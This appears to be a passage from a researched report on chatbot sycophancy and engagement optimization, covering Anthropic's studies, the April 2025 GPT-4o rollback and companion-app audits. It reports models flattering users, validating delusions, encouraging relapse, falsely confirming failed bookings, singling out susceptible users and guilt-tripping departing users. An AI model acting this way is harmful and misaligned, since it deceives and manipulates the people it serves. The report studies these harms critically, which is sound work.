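Anthropic has data on how people rate such exchanges outside the laboratory. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Claude for "disempowerment potential", meaning exchanges that could give users false beliefs or in which users left moral judgements or personal decisions to the chatbot. Severe cases were rare, and the most common kind, a risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In some of these, Claude told users that they really were prophets, or supported their belief that organised groups were persecuting them.

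The comparison of ratings used a separate set of more than 500,000 interactions that users had marked thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of thumbs up than the average conversation. This held for all three kinds of disempowerment potential, and the patterns were consistent across subject areas.

But in conversations with signs of actual harm, approval depended on the kind of harm. It was still above average when a user appeared to have adopted a false belief, and most of these users went on believing it. Approval was far below average when the chatbot appeared to have led a user to act or judge against their own values. Some users had sent a relative or former partner a message that Claude had drafted, and came back to say things like "I regretted it instantly".

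Part of this contrast comes from the method. A transcript shows that an action went wrong mainly when the user returns and says so, and such a user is unlikely to press thumbs up. Even so, the contrast suggests that ratings can warn of harm when the user discovers it before giving the rating. Nobody knows, though, how the same users would have rated a more cautious answer.

Over the year to late 2025, the share of rated interactions with disempowerment potential rose. Sharma, McCain and colleagues cannot say why. Users may have become more willing to talk about personal troubles, or more vulnerable people may have started giving feedback. They also suggest that as models improve, people send fewer complaints about basic failures, so problematic exchanges make up more of the feedback. This would match the pattern in the earlier table of faults.

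Developers can train reward models on more than raw approval. The same team used 360 artificial prompts, designed to invite disempowering replies, to test one that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Choosing the best-scoring of up to 32 answers did not much change how common such replies were, so the reward model neither reproduced nor corrected for users' apparent preference for them.

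Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) found that Claude was most sycophantic in conversations about spirituality and relationships. A classifier searched conversations with about 639,000 users from March and April 2026 and picked out roughly 38,000 in which people asked what they should do in their own lives. A second classifier checked whether Claude pushed back when it should have, kept to its position and praised in proportion to merit. It found sycophancy in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships.

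Relationships are a much more common subject than spirituality and accounted for about a third of all the sycophantic guidance. Users objected to Claude's answers in 21% of conversations about relationships, compared with an average of 15% on other subjects. Across all the guidance conversations, Claude was sycophantic twice as often when the user objected (18%) as when the user didn't (9%).

Anthropic then wrote artificial conversations based on the ways users had objected, and trained its next models on them. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions when both were tested on continuing real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic. Much else changed between the two models, so Anthropic does not claim that the new data caused the improvement. Anthropic found the problem by classifying Claude's responses, without relying on a fall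 in ratings that might never have happened.

### When only a few users reward the harm

Only about one in 190 conversations in Anthropic's sample involved sycophantic guidance. An average over all users can easily hide behaviour this rare, and training on user feedback can produce behaviour that is even rarer and worse.

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a model directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. They used a second language model to simulate the users, because a trial on real people would have been costly and possibly unethical. The model they trained was Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training.

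In one setting, users talked to the chatbot as they would to a therapist and approved when it supported a harmful wish, such as returning to drug use. In another, users asked it to book travel and could not see that the booking tool had failed. Within a few rounds of training, the chatbot was encouraging the harmful wishes and telling users that their failed bookings had gone through.

A model will predictably become harmful if every user rewards harm. Williams and colleagues therefore changed the therapy setting so that only a few users rewarded encouragement of harmful behaviour and the rest rated sensibly. Short background notes described the few as gullible or overdependent and the rest as independent. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the trained model encouraged harmful behaviour in that group and gave everyone else appropriate advice. The same happened when the notes did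 not describe these users as gullible.

Total reward is highest when each group of users gets the answers it approves of, so training on user ratings reinforces the use of any cue that distinguishes the groups. The model can learn to do this without planning to exploit anyone. Training on paid annotators' ratings gives less opportunity for this, because the model usually has no information about the person who will judge its answer.

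Averages hide the problem. Suppose that 2% of conversations are with susceptible users, who approve of 90% of encouraging answers and 40% of cautious ones. If the model switches from cautious to encouraging answers for these users alone, overall approval rises by 1 percentage point (2% of 50), and an A/B test shows a small improvement. A reviewer who reads 50 randomly chosen conversations has a 36% chance of seeing none with a susceptible user.

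Public benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity did not detect the problem either. The model trained with 2% susceptible users scored the same on them as it had before training. Mixing in safety data, even as 75% of the total, improved the benchmark scores but did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. Williams and colleagues also had another model remove harmful conversations from the training data, which often reduced the harm. In the booking setting, however, the chatbot stopped claiming false success and began to talk users out of travelling, which the filter detected less reliably. When the researchers had the therapy model write out its reasoning, it almost always justified harmful answers as good for the user.

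The users were simulated and the models were small, the largest with 27 billion parameters, so the 2% result shows that such targeting can arise but is weak evidence of how often it does. Recent models do adjust their agreement to the user. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues placed a profile of the user directly before the question, undeserved agreement rose by about seven percentage points on average across 14 models. The profile alone caused that rise, with no further training, so it is not evidence that developers' training has singled out vulnerable people. It does show that models respond to the kind of cue that such targeting would need.

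### Deserved agreement, lasting harm and obvious flattery

Users are often right, and a chatbot that withheld agreement when they are right would be worse. Much of the preference that Bhattacharjee and colleagues measured was for validating true claims, which no developer should want to train away. People may also have good reasons to hand over a task. Someone who asks for a draft of a difficult message may dislike writing, and Sharma, McCain and colleagues accept that the ratings in their study could reflect a robust wish to defer. How often a model agrees is therefore a poor measure of sycophancy. The relevant evidence concerns undeserved agreement, as with the Reddit posts and the invalid claims in Chatbot Arena.

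It is much less certain whether the harm lasts. Cheng and colleagues measured attitudes straight after a single reply or conversation, and a participant who felt vindicated then may have apologised a week later. The Claude study mostly measured the potential for harm and found few cases of actual harm. It cites two randomised trials of sustained use, by Kirk and colleagues and by Luettgau and colleagues, neither of which found a discernible long-term benefit to well-being. This is evidence against validation having benefits that a short experiment would miss, but it doesn't show that validation causes lasting harm. In the launch example, this means there is good evidence that c is above zero in the short run for personal quarrels, but little evidence of its size over months.

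People also dislike some flattery. The Community Alignment annotators marked down validation of invalid moral claims, and more strongly, by 7.7 points, when users made unsupported claims about themselves. Most raters in the misconception test chose the truth. This dislike gives developers a safeguard against flattery that people recognise, but not a dependable one, since OpenAI's flattering April 2025 update did well with users in its trial.

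A dislike of flattery is no safeguard against flattery that people fail to recognise. If users give low ratings to gushing praise and high ratings to a calm verdict that they were right all along, training on those ratings will produce less of the praise and more of the verdicts. The replies in Cheng and colleagues' experiments were verdicts of this kind, and they worked equally well in a warm, human-like style and in a neutral, machine-like one.

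## The GPT-4o update of April 2025 and what followed

In a live trial, OpenAI's users preferred a flattering version of GPT-4o, much as the participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments preferred the endorsing chatbot. The case is unusually well documented. OpenAI published two statements within days of withdrawing the update, and journalists later interviewed dozens of current and former employees, some anonymously. The company and the press agree on the main events but differ on whether anyone had identified the fault before launch. Lawsuits over GPT-4o contain allegations of harm to particular users but little information about how the update passed its tests.

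### The checks before launch

OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year. Engineers often tested many small training changes separately, then combined them into a single model for each update. That model went through several checks, which OpenAI describes in its post-mortem of 2 May 2025.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
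|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Test sets for maths, coding, chat quality, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert spot checks | Experienced staff talking to the model at length | Some testers said it felt slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly help given to malicious users, plus questions about suicide and health | Did not block the launch |
| Small A/B test | Thumbs up and down, side-by-side choices, usage patterns | Users seemed to like it |

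None of these checks measured sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec, the public document on how its models should behave, already discouraged it. OpenAI researchers were also studying related problems, such as users' emotional reliance on the chatbot, but their work was not yet part of the release process. The safety evaluations could stop a launch, but they mainly covered users with bad intentions. OpenAI also tested for false statements and deception, but it used those tests more to track progress than to block a launch. A chatbot that told a well-meaning user that a bad plan was brilliant could pass all of these checks.

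### How separate improvements added up to flattery

The April update included changes to how the model used feedback, memory and newer data. One of these changes was the thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward signal. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they may have made the model sycophantic. OpenAI believes the combined changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It does not say what the primary signal measured.

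A made-up example shows how this can happen without any single change looking dangerous. Suppose that making an answer more flattering lowers its score on the primary signal by 0.3 points and raises its score on user approval by 0.5, and that training maximises a weighted average of the two.

| Weight on primary signal | Weight on user approval | Net effect of flattery on reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | −0.24 + 0.10 = −0.14 |
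| 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.21 + 0.15 = −0.06 |
| 0.6 | 0.4 | −0.18 + 0.20 = +0.02 |

Suppose two separate changes each shift the weights by 0.1. An engineer who tests each change alone finds that training still discourages flattery, even though the two changes together make training encourage it.

OpenAI had seen cases in which the chatbot's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse, but it had no evidence that this happened broadly. Its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, gave a simpler explanation, that the company had focused too much on short-term feedback.

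### The launch of HH

The fullest press account is *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation reprinted by Khaleej Times. It is based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers narrowed many candidate versions of the April update to the few with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, then tested those on some users. The clear winner was a version known internally as HH. According to four employees, users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

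That second advantage mattered to the product team. Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told the reporters that OpenAI began tracking hourly, daily, weekly and monthly use in early 2023, and that some colleagues did not see why it mattered. By April 2025, the rate at which users returned each day or week had become an important measure. In its post-mortem, OpenAI lists usage patterns among the things its A/B tests record, but says of this update only that users appeared to like it, so the evidence for the higher return rate comes only from the employees' accounts.

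HH then went to Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. One member told the Times that the team found HH off because it prolonged conversations and validated users too much. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy.

The employees' account is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's post-mortem, which says that hands-on testing did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. The two accounts could both be true if the Slack discussion never entered the formal test results. But if the employees are right, staff had noticed the problem more than OpenAI suggests, and the company more clearly overruled their concerns.

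The two accounts agree about the decision. OpenAI writes that it had to weigh good evaluations and users' approval against a few experts' subjective impressions, and that siding with the users was wrong. The decision was understandable at the time, because expert impressions are often mistaken, as they were at Microsoft, and the testers had no measurements to set against the A/B test results. But OpenAI discounted its staff's judgement because automated tests and A/B tests had found no problems, even though it had sought that judgement because such tests could miss them.

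### The reversal to GG

OpenAI began releasing HH on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The A/B test had gone well, but OpenAI's most vocal users hated the new version and immediately complained that it was calling them geniuses. One user mockingly asked whether a café serving soggy cereal was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that the idea had potential.

By Sunday OpenAI had decided to withdraw HH. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives before every conversation, to reduce the flattery immediately. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

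The complaints revealed a problem that the metrics had not, probably because this flattery was so easy to recognise. A person who knows that a soggy cereal café is a poor idea can see that an answer praising it is wrong. A screenshot will convince others, but someone who hopes to open a café may just be pleased by the praise.

OpenAI restored a version from late March, known as GG, which it said in a statement on 29 April had "more balanced behavior". Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, had written on X that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic and annoying, and Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG was one of them. They write that OpenAI did not go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in maths, science and coding. GG again became the default version for hundreds of millions of people, and GPT-4o remained the default model until GPT-5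 replaced it in August.

OpenAI therefore compared the flattering version with a slightly less flattering one, which it treated as normal. An A/B test of any later fix would have used the same baseline.

The difference between HH and GG also matters for judging the harm. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, of whom nine were hospitalized and three died. We cannot tell from their investigation how many of these crises the chatbot caused. But HH was live for less than a week, and the reporters describe people using the chatbot for hours a day through the spring and summer, so HH can account for only a small part of that use. If the model contributed to these crises, much of that contribution must have come from the versions that OpenAI kept.

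In March, the month before the update, Altman and other leaders received emails from delighted customers who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe to them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, told the Times that these emails alerted the company to the new behaviour. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for psychological distress.

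In its post-mortem, OpenAI promised to:

- treat problems of behaviour, such as deception, unreliability and personality, as grounds for blocking a launch, even when A/B tests look good
- give spot checks more weight in the final decision
- add tests for sycophancy to the release process
- improve its offline evaluations and A/B tests
- offer some updates first to volunteers who want to give feedback
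- announce even subtle changes, with their known limitations

The first promise matters most because it would let a warning like the Model Behavior team's stop a release. But it leaves the decision with the same company, under the same commercial pressures.

### GPT-5 and the users who missed GPT-4o

GPT-5 validated users less and pushed back more against delusional ideas. OpenAI listed reduced sycophancy among the model's main advances. On an offline sycophancy test, the new default model did nearly three times as well as the latest GPT-4o. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users. These are OpenAI's own figures, but counting sycophantic replies in a live trial was a real improvement because it gave decision-makers a metric that flattery would make worse, which HH's trial had lacked.

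A further update on 3 October 2025 concerned users in distress. OpenAI says that it worked with more than 170 mental health experts and reduced the number of replies that fell short of its standards by 65% to 80%. Its analysis of a sample of conversations also gave an idea of how many people were at stake. About 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries convert to 560,000 people. (Many would have shown such signs without ever using a chatbot.)

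Other users resented the change. Some told OpenAI that GPT-5 was colder and that they felt they had lost a friend. The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026) recounts that the company removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when GPT-5 came out, then soon restored it for paying subscribers after they protested. In mid-October, Altman wrote that OpenAI had mitigated the serious mental health problems, and customers could soon choose among personalities such as "friendly" and "quirky".

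These users had a fair complaint, since a chatbot can be warm without endorsing mistakes, and adults may reasonably prefer a friendly tone. But a team following the metrics would find it hard to distinguish users who think an update is too cold from users who dislike that it no longer agrees with everything, because both complaints appear as lower approval and fewer visits.

The same month, Turley declared a "Code Orange" to all employees. Four people with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he said OpenAI was facing the greatest competitive pressure in its history and that the safer chatbot was not connecting with users. His message linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. Such a goal is ordinary for a consumer business, and a faster or more accurate chatbot could also meet it. But Turley presented it alongside a complaint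 that the safer model lacked appeal, which gave anyone proposing a warmer version a strong argument.

### The December memo

In early December 2025, Altman declared a "code red" in response to competition from Google. Brad Lightcap, OpenAI's chief operating officer, told Fortune (2025) that it would force the company to focus. *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google* (Schechner, Jin and Hagey, 2025), published in the Wall Street Journal, reports that Altman told staff in a memo to put side projects on hold for eight weeks and improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". Those signals include one-click feedback from users, as opposed to professional evaluations of the chatbot's answers.

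According to the Journal, a shift towards such feedback had helped make GPT-4o sycophantic. A translation of the article in the Greek newspaper To Vima includes more detail on the method. ChatGPT offered users side-by-side comparisons millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained GPT-4o on a selection of the answers they chose. People who worked on the training said the company called this "local user preference optimization", or LUPO. One person who had worked on the model described the resulting growth in daily users as striking, and much more than a small but statistically significant gain. Managers showed GPT-4o's contribution to that growth on internal dashboards and publicised it at staff meetings.

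OpenAI's post-mortem singled out the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal that was new in April, but side-by-side choices have a similar weakness, since people favour agreement in those too. If LUPO had already shaped GG, that would explain why the restored version was sycophantic without the April signal.

Altman also wrote in his memo that OpenAI should be at the top of rankings such as LM Arena, as quoted in Tangermann's *Details Emerge on Sam Altman’s Panic Sweats*. LM Arena was formerly called Chatbot Arena, and its voters showed a marked preference for undeserved validation in Bhattacharjee and colleagues' data. A developer can climb that ranking by improving its answers, but flattery would also help.

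The Journal reports that Altman believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of training on user feedback and could now get the benefits. An OpenAI spokeswoman denied that popularity and research were in conflict, and said the company planned to spread the benefits of advanced AI through wide use of its products. Altman may be right, because a developer that measures sycophancy directly can reject candidate models that flatter and still use ratings for tasks such as spotting broken answers. Whether this safeguard works depends on how good the sycophancy test is and on whether managers will accept losing daily users when a model fails it.

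### GPT-4o's retirement and the tests of 2026

In *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, OpenAI announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said business, enterprise and education customers could keep using the model in their own custom chatbots until 3 April, and outside developers could still use it through the company's programming interface (API).

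The announcement did not mention sycophancy. OpenAI said that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day, and that feedback from those who missed its warmth had shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. The 0.1% figure is a weak measure of how much people liked GPT-4o, because the model was no longer the default and OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. It does show that OpenAI lost very little usage by retiring the model when it did. OpenAI had brought the model back in August 2025, when it seemed to have more usage to lose.

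For its 2026 models, OpenAI has published less about sycophancy as such. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026), from May, nor OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), from August, has a separate sycophancy score among its safety results. OpenAI may still run such a test internally. What the two documents do report is how models behave in long simulated conversations about mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, which OpenAI deliberately makes difficult. The August document gives the percentage of replies that complied with company policy:

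| Subject | GPT-5.3 Instant | GPT-5.5 Instant, May launch | GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | GPT-5.6 Sol, August |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 98.4 | 99.6 | 99.1 | 98.1 |
| Emotional reliance | 98.7 | 96.5 | 98.9 | 96.1 |
| Self-harm | 81.6 | 83.9 | 96.7 | 90.1 |

These tests cover some sycophantic behavior but don't replace a test for sycophancy. Praising a bad business plan, or calmly assuring a user that they were right in a quarrel, would probably break none of the policies.

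In the August release, as in April 2025, OpenAI gave a good result with real users more weight than a warning from another source. GPT-5.6 Sol broke policy in 9.9% of its replies in self-harm tests, three times the 3.3% of the model it replaced, and OpenAI calls the decline in performance statistically significant. It launched the model anyway, explaining that online trials had shown no increase in undesirable replies and that it would keep monitoring and look into the disparity. The online check was much better evidence than the one in April 2025 because it counted bad replies instead of satisfied users. But conversations about self-harm are rare, so a trial needs a great many users before it can rule out a rise.

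### A quick correction or a partial one

OpenAI can fairly say that correction after release worked. Users complained, the company acted within three days, and it published an unusually frank account of its mistake. GPT-5 then scored much better on sycophancy, and outside researchers have found improvement too. Digital Trends' *ChatGPT’s yes-man era may finally be coming to an end* summarises a Wall Street Journal report of October 2026 that cites two studies. One, from City University of New York and King's College London, found GPT-5.2 substantially safer than GPT-4o. The other, by the non-profit laboratory Transluce, found GPT-5.6 Sol less likely to reinforce apparent delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026), a study of how models respond to delusional beliefs over long conversations, concludes that the safer models prove such harms can be resisted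 and that developers should now have to meet the standard those models set.

The less favourable reading, that the quick correction removed only the flattery people were laughing at, better fits the months from April to August 2025. OpenAI withdrew HH within days but left in place for more than three months a version that its chief executive considered sycophantic, partly to keep gains on other measures. The system that had produced the problem also stayed attractive, as the December memo shows. The evidence since GPT-5 favours a real improvement, but it took months and a new model, and OpenAI's managers were still trying to win back the appeal it had cost them.

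The size of the improvement is harder to determine. OpenAI told the Journal that its newer models followed policy in about 99% of replies in long simulated conversations about self-harm, compared with 86% for an earlier model. The August system card gives 90.1% for GPT-5.6 Sol on a test of this kind, so the figure evidently depends on the test or the version. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), which describes 56 conversations of 20 turns each with GPT-4o and GPT-5, reports very different results through the API and the ordinary chat interface. Most researchers test through the API, so their results may not reflect what ChatGPT's users experience.

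The rollback was least likely to fix the model's quiet agreement with users. TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’* describes a small informal test in which ChatGPT was told in one conversation that social media had made people happier and in another that it had made them lonelier. The chatbot partly agreed with the first claim and answered "Broadly, yes" to the second. One pair of answers proves little, since the evidence may favour the second claim. A developer could measure how far its model's opinions follow the user's by testing thousands of such pairs on questions where the evidence is evenly balanced.

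## Chatbots designed or trained to keep users coming back

HH, the flattering version of GPT-4o, won its trial partly because users came back to it more often, according to OpenAI employees. Developers can also train a chatbot directly for return visits. Every user generates data on whether they reply and come back, so these data are far more plentiful than ratings and cost almost nothing to collect. The incentive to use them is strongest for companion apps, whose chatbots play a friend, a partner or a fictional character. These apps earn money from subscriptions, advertisements and paid extras, all of which depend on continued use.

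### Training on whether the user replies

Chai Research, the company behind one such app, published its method early. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023), the team started with GPT-J, an open model that is small by today's standards, and trained it further on novels because ordinary dialogue had made it dull. They then trained a reward model to predict which replies were engaging. The app's own logs supplied the labels, of which they tried three kinds:

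- **Continuation:** a reply is good if the user sends another message (or, in some versions, several more).
- **No retry:** a reply is good if the user doesn't press the button that asks for a different one.
- **Stars:** a reply is good if the user rates it highly enough. The app asked for ratings on 5% of replies, and 84% of the ratings were the maximum of four stars.

For each user message, the chatbot wrote four candidate replies, the reward model scored them, and the app showed the one with the highest score. This selection can greatly change what users see, even though the chatbot itself stays the same. If one candidate in five ends on a cliffhanger and the reward model always scores those highest, 59% of the replies shown will end on one (1 − 0.8⁴). With 16 candidates, the figure is 97%.

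Labels taken from behaviour had much more effect than ratings. A reward model trained on 12 million examples of continuation lengthened conversations by 51%, while the best of those trained on stars managed about 10%. Irvine and colleagues then followed groups of new users for 30 days and compared three reward models with the same chatbot without one:

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Retention on day 30 |
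|---|---|---|
| The user continues | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These changes are relative, so if 10% of users would otherwise have been active on day 30, the last row means about 13% were. The margin of error on each retention figure is about 4.5 points, so the order of the bottom two rows is uncertain.

The label that lengthened conversations most raised retention least. Chai usually tested retention only for versions that had set a new record for conversation length in a test of about 12 hours. That rule could easily have discarded the no-retry version, which raised retention twice as much as the continuation version. Asking for another reply is a mild complaint, so the no-retry version probably kept people by giving them fewer bad replies, which is a real benefit. But Irvine and colleagues did not measure how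 users fared, and return rates alone would show the 30% gain without showing whether it came from better stories or stronger hooks.

The continuation label marks the last reply in every conversation as a failure, even if it is a kind goodnight to someone who needs to sleep. Training on this label therefore discourages goodbyes. Meta's chatbot had the opposite problem and said goodbye too often after it was trained on hearts.

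### What companion apps do when users say goodbye

De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, studied how companion chatbots respond when a user tries to leave. They audited six popular apps by having GPT-4o play a user who exchanged four messages with the chatbot and then said goodbye. They repeated this 200 times per app, and two of the researchers classified the replies.

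In five of the apps, an average of 37% of the replies used emotional manipulation, such as making users feel guilty or hinting that they would miss something. The rate was 59% for PolyBuzz, 57% for Talkie, 31% for Replika, 26.5% for Character.ai and 13.5% for Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, a well-being app run by a public benefit corporation, never did this, so a companion chatbot can evidently let users leave without manipulating them.

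The audit does not show why the chatbots behaved this way. Training for engagement could cause it, but so could a developer's instructions or a character written to be clingy. Chai, which is publicly known to train its chatbots for engagement, had the lowest rate of the five.

To measure the effect on users, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 American adults talk to a companion chatbot for 15 minutes and then say goodbye. The chatbot answered with a friendly farewell or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read one of these replies, imagined receiving it, and rated how likely they would be to stop using the app.

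| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds spent afterwards | Intention to stop using the app (0–100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Complains of getting no answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

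All five replies kept people chatting longer. De Freitas and colleagues describe the largest effect as up to 14 times as much engagement, though that was about three more messages and 80 more seconds.

People kept chatting for reasons other than enjoyment. The "one more thing" reply worked by making them curious, and a further experiment found that it had no effect on how much they expected to enjoy continuing. The other replies worked partly by making people angry, which led them to send more messages but not to stay longer. When the chatbot claimed to grab their arm, a third of those who answered objected, with messages such as "Are you threatening me?". These objections count as engagement when it is measured by the number of messages. Across the five manipulative replies, 75% of the people who kept chatting said again that they wanted to leave, and many stayed only to be polite.

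### Short-run gains and later losses

Three of the manipulative replies (the arm-grabbing, the complaint and the declaration of need) made people significantly more inclined to stop using the app. A short test can end before any resulting loss of users shows up.

Suppose users send 40 messages a day and 3% of them leave for good each day. A needy farewell adds 1.4 messages a day but raises the daily loss to 3.5%. (These numbers are invented, apart from the extra messages, which are close to the arm-grabbing result.) Compared with the old version, total messages are then:

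- 2% higher over the first week
- 3% lower over the first 30 days
- 11% lower over the users' whole time with the app

A one-week A/B test that counted messages would favour the needy farewell. The return rate would show the problem earlier, since 78% of users would remain after a week instead of 81%. A developer who tracked retention or kept a holdout group would have a commercial reason to remove the feature.

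That safeguard may not work for the most effective reply, the "one more thing" cliffhanger. Readers recognised it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye, but it did not make them more inclined to leave the app. If real users react the same way, even a long holdout will show only the gain, and the cliffhanger will look like a success indefinitely, rather than for a few weeks like the needy farewell.

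The evidence on leaving is weaker than the evidence on staying, because participants imagined a single exchange and nobody observed whether they left. The experiment's neutral reply was also a curt "Okay. That's all for now", which may have made the cliffhanger seem better by comparison. Someone who has chosen a possessive character may even like being asked to stay.

### Heavy users of ChatGPT

Some people also return to general-purpose chatbots for company. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of existing users and a randomised trial, both by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab.

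In the first study, automated classifiers searched more than 3 million conversations for signs of emotional use, and 4,076 users of ChatGPT's voice mode answered a survey. Only a minority of respondents considered the chatbot a friend. Even among about 6,000 heavy users, most showed a typical sign of emotional use in fewer than 1% of their conversations, but a small number showed some signs in more than half.

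The trial enrolled 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed it. They agreed to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned two things:

- the version: text, a voice with a neutral manner, or a voice with a more engaging manner
- the subject: personal topics, non-personal topics, or whatever the participant liked

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports no significant effect of the assigned conditions on loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot or problematic use of it. An earlier analysis, which Phang and colleagues summarise, found voice users better off than text users after adjusting for time spent. But using voice or text may have changed how long people talked, so this adjusted comparison is less reliable than directly comparing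 the randomly assigned groups.

The researchers did not assign how much time people spent with the chatbot, but those who chose to use it more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever version they had. Among the top tenth by time spent, contact with other people fell over the month and emotional dependence rose. Measured by return rate, these people would be the product's most successful cases.

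### Whether lonely people simply use chatbots more

The link between heavy use and worse outcomes doesn't show that use causes harm, because lonely people may use chatbots more. A chatbot could help its heaviest users most and still look harmful. Suppose lonely people start at 3 on a four-point loneliness scale and chat for 20 minutes a day, while others start at 2 and chat for 5. If every 10 minutes of daily use lowers loneliness by 0.1, the heavy users end at 2.8 and the others at 1.95, so the heavy users are still much lonelier even though the chatbot helped them more.

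The OpenAI and MIT trial partly answers this objection, because it measured loneliness and social contact at the start as well as the end. Starting differences alone therefore can't explain why heavy users' contact with other people fell. Events during the month still could. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may see fewer people and talk to a chatbot more, with neither causing the other. (The researchers first measured dependence and problematic use only after a week, so they missed any early change.)

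*Chatbot Companionship* (2024), a study of people who already used companion chatbots, found no significant direct relationship between session length and loneliness. People who used the chatbots more had smaller social networks, but they may have withdrawn from others or had few friends to begin with. To find out, researchers would have to randomise how much people use a chatbot, for example by giving some of them a daily limit.

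The trial also had no group that went without ChatGPT. On average, participants were less lonely at the end than at the start and spent less time with other people, but without that comparison the trial can't show how much the chatbot caused either change.

### Trials of attachment and companionship

Random assignment gives firmer evidence about attachment. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly a chatbot sought a relationship with its user. The researchers used a steering vector, a pattern they could add to or subtract from a model's internal activity at a chosen strength. Participants used the chatbots over the course of a month.

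Relationship-seeking versions of the chatbot increased every measure of attachment. The effect was greatest when the relationship-seeking was moderate, so a developer who tuned a chatbot for attachment would stop well before it became cloying. Distress at the thought of separation grew by 1.9 percentage points a week across all versions, and faster with relationship-seeking ones. Over the same month, users' sense of being understood by the chatbot and connected to it fell by 1.7 points a week, again faster with relationship-seeking versions.

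People became more reluctant to lose the chatbot even though they felt less close to it. The researchers decided who got which version, so the difference between versions can't be explained by lonely people choosing friendlier chatbots. If attachment brings people back, the friendlier version would have a higher return rate, and only a survey would show that the relationship was getting worse. Attachment also makes a later correction harder, because users may grieve for a feature that the company removes.

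Other trials had less worrying results. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) assigned people to chat with Replika or play word games. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), which covers 183 people over 21 days, chatting had no overall effect on loneliness, social health or human relationships compared with the games. Four weeks after the trial, the games had proved more habit-forming than Replika.

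This is a reason not to treat every return visit as a sign of a problem, since the word games would have ranked above Replika on return rate. But the trial was small and assigned the chatbot to people who may not have wanted one. Its average could easily miss harm to the few who become heavy users.

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), co-written by De Freitas, reports that daily conversations with an AI companion reduced participants' loneliness over a week. Participants who sent more messages had a larger reduction, the opposite of the pattern among ChatGPT's heavy users. That correlation was exploratory and only just significant (p = 0.046). The conversations lasted about 15 minutes each, so the study provides little evidence about people who talk for hours. Participants in both this study and the ChatGPT trial chose how much to write, so neither correlation shows how more use would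 affect a given person.

A developer could periodically ask a random sample of users how often they see other people and whether they want to use the chatbot less. This would help distinguish users whom the chatbot comforts from users who have stopped calling friends.

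## Facebook and YouTube: engagement gains against internal findings of harm

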